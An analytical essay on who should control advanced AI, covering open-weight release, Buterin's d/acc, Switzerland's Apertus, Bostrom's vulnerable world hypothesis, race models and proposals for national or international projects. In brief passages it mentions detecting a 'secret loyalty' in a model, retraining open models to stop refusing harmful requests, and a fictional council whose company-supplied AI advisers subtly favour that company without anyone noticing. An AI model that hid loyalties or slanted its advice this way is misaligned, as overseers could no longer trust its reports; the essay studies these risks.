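Courts, regulators and auditors try to restrain the few who control advanced AI. Another approach is to give more people their own AI, so that they depend less on the leading developers and on the governments that can command those developers.

### The case for wide access

Buterin argues in his December 2025 essay "Balance of power" for deliberately spreading know-how, because closed software slows its spread. He had explained part of his motive the year before, in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as human extinction, at 8 or 9 per cent, but he also feared the obvious remedy, because an organisation strong enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI could become a world government that nobody could escape.

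Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, makes a similar case in his essay *All Watched Over* (2026). He compares today's AI with the computers of the 1960s, which were huge, expensive and unpopular with people who distrusted the military. Some Californian hobbyists thought small, cheap machines could free people, and their work led to the personal computer.

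Barak admits that AI is moving the other way because developers make it more intelligent by using more computing power. But he thinks people and legislators can still decide who controls it, even if it means giving up some efficiency. He believes no party, not even a well-behaved AI system, should have a monopoly on intelligence, because a model's good character can't replace democracy.

Barak takes the dangers seriously but distrusts anyone who wants sole control to prevent them. He notes that the McCarthy era had real Soviet spies, and that Americans still came to regret the freedoms they gave up. He also doubts that centralised means can lead to a decentralised future, and compares this to violent revolutions, which often end in dictatorship.

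Barak's warning seems too broad. In 1956 the American telephone monopoly Bell settled an antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license its existing patents free of charge. The economists Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and Schnitzer found that this led to a lasting increase in innovation, except in telephone equipment, where Bell could still shut out competitors. So a central authority can spread a technology, at least one it doesn't hold itself. The warning is more convincing when a government or company would have to give up its own power.

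### Using a model and changing it

People can run an open-weight model on their own machines and retrain it, which gives them much more control than customers of a closed model, who can only use it. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) calls a model fully open only if its developer also publishes the training data, the code, the training recipe and the values that guide its behaviour.

The difference matters most when a supplier withdraws access. After the US government's order of June 2026, every customer of Claude Fable 5 lost the model at once. A French company running a downloaded model would have kept its own. Published training data can also help outsiders look for a secret loyalty in a model. Lamerton and Roger found this easier than exposing one by questioning the model. But nobody could read all the data used to train the first Apertus models, because 15 trillion tokens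 would take a person tens of thousands of years to read.

Running a large model also takes expensive hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes of memory, far more than most laptops have. A trillion-parameter model needs 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, which would take at least thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes each. Anyone may download such a model, but most people would have to rent a machine to run it.

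The freedom to modify a model also makes it easier to misuse. If a hospital can retrain an open-weight model on its own records, a criminal can retrain the same model to stop refusing harmful requests. With a closed model, the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. Giving many people access to a model but little freedom to modify it is therefore safer against criminals, but gives people less protection from the developer.

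### Ways to spread know-how

Open-weight release, publicly owned AI and three other measures that Buterin favours would spread different things.

| Measure | What it spreads | What stays concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Finished models that people can alter and keep | The computing power to train new ones |
| Interoperability without the platform's permission | Customers and their data | The models |
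| Limits on non-compete agreements | Skills and unwritten know-how | Computing power and the money to hire |
| A tax on closed technology | Probably older models first | The newest models |
| Public computing power and models | Use, inspection and training experience | The supply of chips and the best models |

Governments could make open-weight release a policy instead of leaving it to developers, for example by requiring companies to publish each model's weights after a year. A one-year rule would change little at present, because open-weight models trail the best models by only about four months. It would matter much more if the companies that now publish their models stopped doing so.

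Interoperability means that products from different companies work together. Companies often prevent it to keep their customers, so Buterin wants people to be free to make compatible products without permission, the way some manufacturers make cheap ink cartridges for other companies' printers. In AI, a program could log in as the user and move years of conversations from one assistant to another. Many model servers already accept requests in OpenAI's format, which makes switching easier for developers.

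The platform can resist by changing its software or going to court. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose browser agent shopped on Amazon for its users. If platforms can exclude such agents, customers may have to use whatever assistants the platforms offer.

A non-compete agreement bars employees from joining a rival for some time after they leave. California has long refused to enforce most of them, which helped OpenAI staff leave and found Anthropic in 2021. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban them across the United States in 2024, but a court blocked the ban and the agency dropped its appeal the following year. Even without such agreements, a researcher who leaves a leading developer needs chips to use what they know. The richest companies can also hire the best people away from smaller ones, so free movement doesn't always help companies that are behind.

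Buterin's tax would be higher for more closed products and fall to zero if the company shared the technology. Suppose a new model earns $10 billion a year if it stays closed and $5 billion if its developer publishes it. A developer that cares only about money will publish it only if the tax exceeds 50 per cent of revenue. An older model might earn $1 billion closed and $900 million open, so the developer would publish it if the tax exceeded 10 per cent. Under a moderate tax, companies would therefore publish mostly older models, which would help followers stay close but not catch up. Officials would also have to decide how much a company must share to count as open, and companies would lobby for a lenient standard.

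### A public model in Switzerland

Governments can also train models themselves. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a fully open model in two sizes. According to Swisscom (2025), a telecommunications company and their main commercial partner, the supercomputing centre provided over 10 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one hour's use of one AI chip) for Apertus and related research. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* also lists 20 million Swiss francs in funding from the group of public institutes that includes both universities.

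The main training run took about 6 million GPU hours and 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, according to the technical report *Apertus* (2025). This was a large project for universities but a tiny one by commercial standards. If OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips in December 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, it could have supplied all 10 million GPU hours in less than six hours.

A new version followed in 2026. The table shows test scores, in per cent, for the larger Apertus models and for Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google with fewer than half as many parameters. All three answered without extended reasoning.

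| Test | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 44.7 | 56.4 | 84.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 78.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 92.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 90.9 |
| Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 77.8 |

Apertus improved a lot in a year, but Google's model did better on all of these tests, including the one about Switzerland. However, Xu and colleagues found that the smaller Apertus model followed instructions more reliably than any other model of similar size that they tested.

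Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus isn't meant to compete with the best private models. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino uses the model to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider. It also describes how Bajour, a Basel news site, searches years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who contradicted themselves. Bajour runs the model locally, so no AI company can switch off this small counterweight to political power.

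People without suitable hardware need someone to run the model for them. *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) describes how Public AI offered Apertus to everyone, using 115,000 GPU hours on 20 computer clusters in more than five countries. Current AI built a chatbot on the same model. According to Petersen's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, EPFL, which helped make Apertus, doesn't run the chatbot or manage its users' data. Others can therefore build on a public model without giving its makers control over their users.

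Public ownership does less to spread hardware. The Swiss supercomputer uses Nvidia chips, and Nvidia engineers helped write *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), about getting it ready. If Nvidia stopped selling to Switzerland, the existing models would still run, but the universities would struggle to train much better ones. A public developer also depends on whoever approves its budget. A government could cut off a public model that embarrassed it, though people who had downloaded the model could keep using it.

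### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Wider access to AI also gives it to people who would misuse it. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

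Nuclear weapons are hard to build because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass had been enough to set off a nuclear explosion. Governments couldn't have kept the secret for long or removed all the glass. Almost nobody wants to destroy a city, but out of billions of people, some would do it out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom calls those who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

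His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably solve the most serious conflicts and coordination problems between states.
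- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them are willing to destroy everything.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

The danger grows with the number of actors, just as the chance of a leak grows with the number of people in a plot. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe if each actor independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing one each year.

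| Actors | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99.995% |

The 0.1 per cent figure is invented, and real actors differ in how much risk they pose. A thousand hospitals with a powerful model are probably less dangerous than ten terrorist groups with one. But a published model can reach millions of people, so even a very low average risk could produce a large total risk.

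Having fewer dangerous people might help surprisingly little. If one attacker could destroy civilisation, cutting the number of willing attackers from 1,000 to 500 would still leave 500 people who could do it. Since nobody knows how many attackers a future catastrophe would require, Bostrom thinks halving the number of willing attackers might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

Bostrom argues that a general solution would need extremely effective policing and strong global governance. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts the police to suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He points out that a despot could use such a system to prevent rebellion, and that a world government with bad aims might never allow an alternative. People who fear concentrated power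 would see either outcome as a catastrophe in itself, and Bostrom leaves open whether the protection would be worth the risk.

Restricting access also does little about dangers that come from the powerful. Bostrom describes a world in which the state that strikes first with nuclear weapons wins, so two governments that fear each other are enough to cause a disaster. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligence, and he expects safety laws to exempt them. Restricting access to ten actors instead of a thousand reduces the risk only if each of the ten is not much more likely to do harm than the others.

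### Defences that anyone can use

Buterin's main reply to the danger of wide access is d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he proposes speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack without giving more power to a central authority. He accepts that spreading AI without better defences is dangerous, because when attack is easier there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking over as everyone's protector and keeping power permanently.

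He divides defence into several kinds:

- *Biological:* cleaner indoor air, early detection of viruses in wastewater, and vaccines that any modern medical facility can make from published instructions.
- *Physical:* equipment that helps people cope on their own, such as solar panels and batteries.
- *Cyber:* more secure software, and proofs that let people confirm a fact about themselves without revealing anything else.
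- *Information:* tools that help people judge claims without trusting one authority, such as prediction markets and Community Notes, which lets users of X add corrections to posts.

Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Air filters already slow the virus, pocket testers detect it, and 60 per cent of people wear a mask or stay home when a tester tells them to. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If filters halve that to 1.5, and people who follow the advice infect 60 per cent fewer others, the average falls to 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks, even though 40 per cent of people ignore the advice and no defence is perfect.

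This approach can stop an epidemic because an epidemic has to keep spreading, whereas a nuclear bomb has to work only once. In the earlier calculation, 1,000 actors would be about as safe as ten undefended actors only if defences stopped 99 of every 100 catastrophes the 1,000 would otherwise cause. The defences would also have to be in place before the attacks, and enough people would have to use them.

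Bostrom proposed something similar to d/acc in 2002, under the name differential technological development. He still favours it, but he thinks that if destruction stays easier than protection, as may be the case with nuclear weapons, it can only delay the danger. Buterin has replied that strong defences in one area can make up for weak ones in another. That may be true in an ordinary war, but secure software can't treat people who are infected in a pandemic.

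Someone also has to pay for defensive technology. Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that markets often provide too little safety and that Buterin doesn't really explain how to change this. Suppose an air filter costs $200 and prevents $100 of illness for its owner and $300 for other people. Its total benefit is twice its price, but a selfish owner won't buy it. A government could subsidise the filter, so d/acc may need a capable state, though not an all-powerful one.

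### Attacks and defences so far

Criminals and spies are already using open-weight models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malicious software called LameHug that used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to write commands for collecting files from infected computers. A competent programmer could have written those commands in advance, so the model probably added little. The attackers reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, which could have cut them off, but they could have avoided that risk by running their own copy.

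Closed models can be misused too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic noticed the attacks and banned the hackers' accounts, which it could not have done if they had been running a downloaded model themselves.

The danger is growing as open-weight models improve. GLM-5.3 can turn Firefox security fixes into attacks, so publishing a fix can help attackers too. Such an attack works only on people who haven't installed the fix, so automatic updates would provide much of the defence.

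AI can also find and repair software flaws before anyone exploits them. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for systems that do this automatically. The finalists' systems found 86 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 68 per cent, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, but the systems also found 18 real ones. DARPA arranged for the finalists to publish their systems, so small organisations can use them.

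Developers may be able to make open-weight models safer by leaving out dangerous biological knowledge. In another study from August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from models' training data. This didn't noticeably harm the models' other abilities, and they remained worse at the subject even after the researchers retrained them on up to 300 million tokens of such material. But they could still use dangerous information that someone included in a question. The models were also small, and a more capable one might work out some of what was missing.

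### If there is little time

Buterin thought the most compelling objection to d/acc was that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, which would leave too little time to rebuild the world's defences. In January 2025, he suggested two ways to slow the development of dangerous technology.

One proposal is to make people pay for harm that AI causes. Vitalik Buterin would hold users and developers liable, and also the owners of equipment that an AI system hijacks. If an AI system took over a laboratory's machines, the laboratory would have to pay for some of the damage, so it would have a reason to secure them beforehand. But a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns, and a military may be beyond the reach of the courts.

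If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could contain a lock that lets them run only if three international bodies sign an approval each week. Every approval would apply to all the chips, so the bodies couldn't stop most developers while letting a favourite continue.

This plan uses central control to keep power distributed, which Barak would distrust, but the three bodies could only stop AI, not use it. Any one of them could still halt large-scale AI everywhere, much as a single deputy could end a session of Poland's old parliament. A government could threaten one of the bodies to get its way, although a shutdown would also stop that government's own locked chips. A country that made its own chips without the lock could keep running AI during a shutdown.

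## One leading AI project or several

If one country kept its AI running after all the others had shut theirs down, it would soon pull ahead. Whether the others could still stop it would depend partly on how their combined power compared with its own.

### When the others can outweigh the leader

Suppose three powers hold 45, 35 and 20 per cent of the resources that matter in a conflict. Any two of them outweigh the third, so the leader has to worry about the others joining forces. If the shares change to 55, 25 and 20 per cent, the two smaller powers have only 45 per cent between them and can't outweigh the leader even if they cooperate perfectly. The concentration index rises only from 0.365 to 0.405, so someone watching the index could easily miss the change.

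It is hard to say which case the world resembles. 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns even 1 per cent, so the rest of the world could easily outweigh any one country by income. But five American companies own about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. If compute came to decide conflicts, the rest of the world could already have too little of it to balance the United States.

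Even with enough resources, the smaller powers have to notice that the leader is growing dangerous, trust each other enough to cooperate, and act before it is too late. AI could make all three harder.

New data centres are visible from space, but a better training method may leave no trace outside the company that discovered it. Rivals could therefore underestimate the leader's share, believing it to be 45 per cent when it was 55. They could also overestimate it and attack a leader that was no threat.

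Trust is difficult even without secrecy. The power with 20 per cent may fear that its partner with 35 per cent will dominate it once they have beaten the leader. The leader can exploit this fear by offering the smallest power a better deal. Each of the smaller powers would also prefer the other to bear most of the burden of resisting.

A leader with 45 per cent of the total needs to grow by only 22 per cent relative to the others to reach half. That would take about three and a half months if its relative size doubled every year. If it doubled every month, it would take nine days, which is less time than most alliances have taken to form.

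### A model of the race

The main objection to having several AI projects is that they may race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice each team would face.

In one model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random skill level between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team whose skill level minus safety level is highest wins. Its AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

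A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Taking the win from a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gains *e* from having built it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

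*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to example values. Dropping all precautions can make up for the largest possible difference in skill when *μ* is 1, but only a quarter of that difference when *μ* is 4.

| Skill range (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Teams | Disaster if nobody knows any team's skill | If each knows its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
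|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Danger rises with the number of teams in every pair of rows in the table, and it falls as enmity between teams decreases. Knowledge increases the danger because teams can see when taking a risk would help them. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. If every team's skill is public, the leader cuts safety whenever the second team is close behind.

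The rule about numbers has an exception when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Extra teams can then make disaster less likely. With enmity of 0.5 and a skill range of 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

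The result about information is a problem for anyone who wants rivals to restrain a leader, because the rivals need to know how strong the leader is. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also prevent the trust that teams would need for an agreement. Publishing some things and not others may help. Evidence that a company is testing its models properly could reassure its rivals, while news that it is two months ahead would probably make them hurry.

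The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, though real customers may prefer a safer product and governments can punish recklessness. More importantly for the choice between one project and several, the only bad outcome in the model is an accident, so a team that built a perfectly safe AI and used it to rule the world would count as a complete success.

### Acting out a race

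*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the competitors in an AI race, usually the American and Chinese governments and one large technology company from each country. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 included some people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

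Each turn represents two years. A team chooses two policy actions, such as signing a treaty or hacking a rival, and decides how to divide its research effort. It can keep either choice secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often using dice. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a team that deploys it usually must roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

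The games often ended badly. In quite a few, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In others, several teams finished on the same turn, and the game ended badly if any one of their systems was unsafe. (If each system had a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one of three was unsafe would be 49 per cent.) Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when one did, at least one team usually broke it in secret.

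No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Many players knew about the dangers and had spent earlier turns warning the other teams about them.

The best endings came when players recognised the problem early, built up trust over several turns and signed verifiable treaties. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also came to think that such treaties should guarantee the independence of both democratic and undemocratic states. Without that guarantee, a government about to lose the race could see the winner's AI as a threat to its existence.

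These results are weak evidence of how likely any of this is. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote up their impressions, with written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The game was built around a race, with faster progress than the facilitators expected in reality. Most players were from Europe or the United States, so the game's Chinese leaders mostly reflected Westerners' ideas of them. Players also had a reason to take risks, because holding back meant missing the climax of the game. A real chief executive who deploys a dangerous system could lose the company. Still, it is discouraging that people who understood the risk took it so consistently.

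### Striking first

The attacks on the leader in these games are an example of a danger that *Gaming the Future* describes. Several countries have nuclear weapons, and if one of them expects another country, or its AI, to take over the world soon, it has a reason to attack while it still can. This is true even if the AI doesn't work or isn't possible, as long as the government believes the threat is real.

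Suppose a government would lose 100 units of whatever it values if a rival took over, and 30 units by starting a war. If the war is certain to prevent a takeover, it is worthwhile once the government thinks a takeover is otherwise more than 30 per cent likely. If the war has only an even chance of preventing one, the threshold rises to 60 per cent.

Now suppose the rival credibly promises to leave other countries alone, so that the government would lose only 40 units if the rival won. Then even an attack certain to succeed would be worthwhile only if a takeover were more than 75 per cent likely. This may be why the facilitators came to value guarantees of independence so highly. But a country that could break such a promise unpunished would have trouble convincing anyone, so it would need to give the guarantee before it had won.

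One dominant project might prevent a race among its own country's companies but still provoke a war with another country. Several evenly matched projects are less likely to panic another country into war, as long as none seems about to pull far ahead.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI by threatening to sabotage any such attempt. States that know an attempt would fail should have no reason to make one. A state would begin with spying and covert cyber attacks on a rival's training runs, and would bomb data centres only as a last resort. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

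Critics, including Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under the new proposal, a state would have to attack first, based on its beliefs about a research project. It might not know when the project had become dangerous, especially if the advance came from a better method rather than a larger data centre. Sabotage might also cause only a short delay, since a developer can keep copies of its models in many places.

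Deterrence, like a coalition, works only if someone sees the danger and acts in time. It doesn't require much trust, because one capable rival may be enough. But it protects governments from each other and does nothing for people whose own government controls the AI.

### One national project

Some people want the United States to merge its leading AI projects into one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the likely effects. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of superintelligence.

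A merger would end the race between American companies, but the benefit might be modest, because teams inside one project can compete too and regulation could restrain companies that stay separate. Some competition also helps safety, because companies look for faults in each other's models and want to seem more responsible than their rivals.

The effect on China is harder to predict. With all its computing power in one place, the United States might extend its lead enough to pause when AI became dangerous. But China might respond with a merger of its own. And if American politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to explain why it should stop.

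A single project could also be either more or less secure than several. Fewer separate security systems could fail, and the government could help strengthen them. But a project that held the country's most advanced AI would be a far more tempting target, so spies would try harder and probably sooner.

It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power. With several projects, experts at one company can examine another's models and have a reason to expose wrongdoing. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best AI to the public instead of keeping it. And because a president's time is limited, a single project would probably have closer ties to the White House than any one of five would. Forethought considers ways to limit these dangers, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But the project's leaders could later change such rules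 more easily than a company could get rid of its competitors.

Forethought thinks it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but guesses that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. That seems right if regulators can keep the race between companies under control. If they can't, a merger could easily be good on balance.

80,000 Hours tells a fictional story about a merged project going wrong. The US government puts all AI development under a council of nine officials and executives. One company gets three of the seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Its models subtly favour the company whenever they assess a proposal, and nobody else has AI good enough to notice. The company never needs to stage a coup. The council's weakness is realistic, because it has to rely on the company for the information it would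 need to control the company.

### A project shared between countries

Several countries could also run a project together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. The aim is to give one project enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments, without giving one country control of superintelligence.

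Most of the detail concerns how to restrain the United States. It would hold 52 per cent of the shares and votes, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that follow the rules, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so no coalition could outvote the United States on them.

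Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The second condition matters more. Companies could own shares but not vote. If they bought the entire 23 per cent and the project counted only countries' votes, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, which is more than two-thirds. It would still need five of the other eight founders to agree, so any four of them could block a decision.

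A vote doesn't stop a government that is willing to ignore it, so the plan includes physical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The model would be encrypted and divided among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt it. But the model has to be decrypted to run, and someone could then copy it or override the switches.

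It may also be hard to persuade the United States to join. Forethought suggests that the other countries could offer money, talented researchers and a secure supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold the machines that the Dutch company ASML supplies, which are needed to make advanced chips. This is countervailing power of the kind Galbraith described, and it would be strongest before the project started, because the United States might no longer need Dutch machines once it had a superintelligence.

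Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that any such arrangement should be temporary, with a final settlement to come later. It also argues that countries outside the project should receive major benefits and credible assurances that the project won't violate their sovereignty. Those assurances would reduce the danger of a first strike, though they might be hard to believe from a group that excluded China.

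### Would secure power make people better?

All these plans treat concentrated power as a serious drawback. Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, thinks the drawback may be smaller than people expect. He assumes that the first superintelligence will obey whoever controls it. In August 2026, he argued that the fewer people control it at first, the better.

The first part of Herd's case is about human nature. He thinks most people wish others more good than harm, and behave badly mainly when they feel threatened or have to compete. Past rulers were never safe, since a king who lost his throne might also lose his life and his family. Rulers were also badly informed, because their subordinates were afraid to tell them the truth. In the late 1950s a Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that production collapsed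 in the years after.

A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would be safe from rivals and could get an honest answer to any question. Herd also thinks such a ruler would have little reason to exploit anyone. Freeing their serfs would have made Russian nobles poorer, but someone with the resources of whole galaxies could make everyone on Earth rich and hardly notice the expense. He expects that most people would become kinder after decades or centuries of safety and reflection.

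In his 2024 essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd compares the spread of self-improving AI to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. Players can hide while their AI improves itself and invents weapons, and whoever attacks first probably wins. Older balances of power lasted because nobody could create a new kind of power in secret within months. Herd accepts that America and China might deter each other for a while. But he thinks preventing everyone else from building such weapons would require constant surveillance, which would concentrate power anyway.

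Herd guesses that one secure ruler would have a 90 to 99 per cent chance of producing a good or very good outcome. He says this estimate rests on limited thought about a question few people have studied, and that the outcome would depend heavily on who the ruler was. He puts the chance of a truly horrible result at 1 to 10 per cent for the people most likely to gain control. Even a 1 per cent chance of permanent tyranny over everyone is a very large risk, but a balance between several powers is risky too. If it had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing into catastrophe each year, the total risk would pass 10 per cent in eleven years.

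The two risks differ, however, in how reversible they are. People have often restored a balance of power after it broke down, as they did in Europe after Napoleon. But nobody could remove a ruler whose power was truly absolute, so recovery would depend on the ruler changing their mind.

### The record of unchecked rulers

The pseudonymous writer cousin_it debated Herd and took the opposite view. He thinks the difference in power between a ruler and the people he rules matters most. King Leopold II of Belgium treated the Belgians well and the Congolese horribly during the same years. Belgium had a parliament and courts, while he ran the Congo as his private property.

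Herd replies that Leopold wanted money from rubber, and that a ruler with a superintelligence wouldn't need forced labour. But people aren't much safer when their labour isn't needed. The early United States had little need for Native Americans' labour, and drove them off their land. A ruler with land to spare might still want people to share his religion, or prefer to create new creatures he liked better. cousin_it also doubts that rulers would accept an AI adviser that tells them they are wrong, since rulers have usually preferred people who agree with them.

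History can't settle the argument, because no ruler has ever had the security that Herd describes. Stalin had defeated his main rivals by the end of the 1920s, and his police still executed roughly 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938. Herd could answer that Stalin never felt safe, which may be true, but it suggests that some people will see enemies however safe they are. The struggle to control the first superintelligence may favour people like that, and Herd himself lists this among the risks.

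Herd's theory also depends on the ruler wanting to improve. People often change because something has gone wrong in their lives, such as a failure or a friend's anger. Someone who could order an AI to remove every discomfort might never have a reason to reconsider anything.

If access to AI is wide, cousin_it argues, defences will improve along with weapons. If someone makes a virus in a basement, someone else's AI can design a cure, and the police will have drones that can shoot down an assassin's drone. He also cites India, which had repeated famines under British rule and none on that scale since independence, as evidence that people do better when they have power over their own affairs.

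Herd answers that defence would have to win against every kind of weapon anyone ever invents, since a single exception could be fatal. This is the vulnerable world hypothesis again, and cousin_it concedes that such an exception is possible. But he thinks the danger from an unchecked ruler is much more certain than that from an imaginary weapon.

Their positions are closer than they first appear. Herd supports spreading today's AI widely, and wants to restrict only systems that could improve themselves rapidly or create weapons of mass destruction. Both would prefer that nobody built an obedient superintelligence, at least until people understand the problem better. Both see control by a few and control by many as bad options, and as the only two left if nobody slows down.

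### Slowing down together

A joint slowdown would give governments time to build safeguards without making them choose a winner. Forethought has proposed a modest version in which the United States would pause the most advanced development for one month when AI crossed certain capability thresholds, and would invite other countries to draft treaties.

The idea gained some support in September 2026. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, which it could do without other companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. No team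 in the simulation games held back its most advanced AI for safety reasons, so the players may have been more reckless than real companies are. But it is easier for a company to delay one of many models than the one that might win the race.

Governments have moved more slowly. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China about superintelligence. Neither commits anyone to slow down, and around the same time Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The channel could still be useful, because a government that can ask about a strange cyber attack is less likely to mistake an accident for the start of a takeover.

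An agreement to slow down would have to make cheating unattractive. Suppose a company could gain 5 units by cheating and would face a penalty of 20 if caught. It would lose on average if the chance of getting caught were above 25 per cent. But if cheating could win the race, and winning was worth 100 units, the same penalty wouldn't be enough even if detection were certain. Inspectors would have to find the cheating early enough for someone to stop it. That may be possible for training runs that need enormous data centres, but it would be much harder for research that needs only a few clever people and a modest number of chips.

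An agreement between AI companies to slow development can turn into a cartel, because companies that meet to discuss safety can also agree to spend less on research, keep prices high or stop hiring each other's staff. Competition law exists partly to prevent such deals, so companies may need the government's permission to coordinate even when their motives are good.

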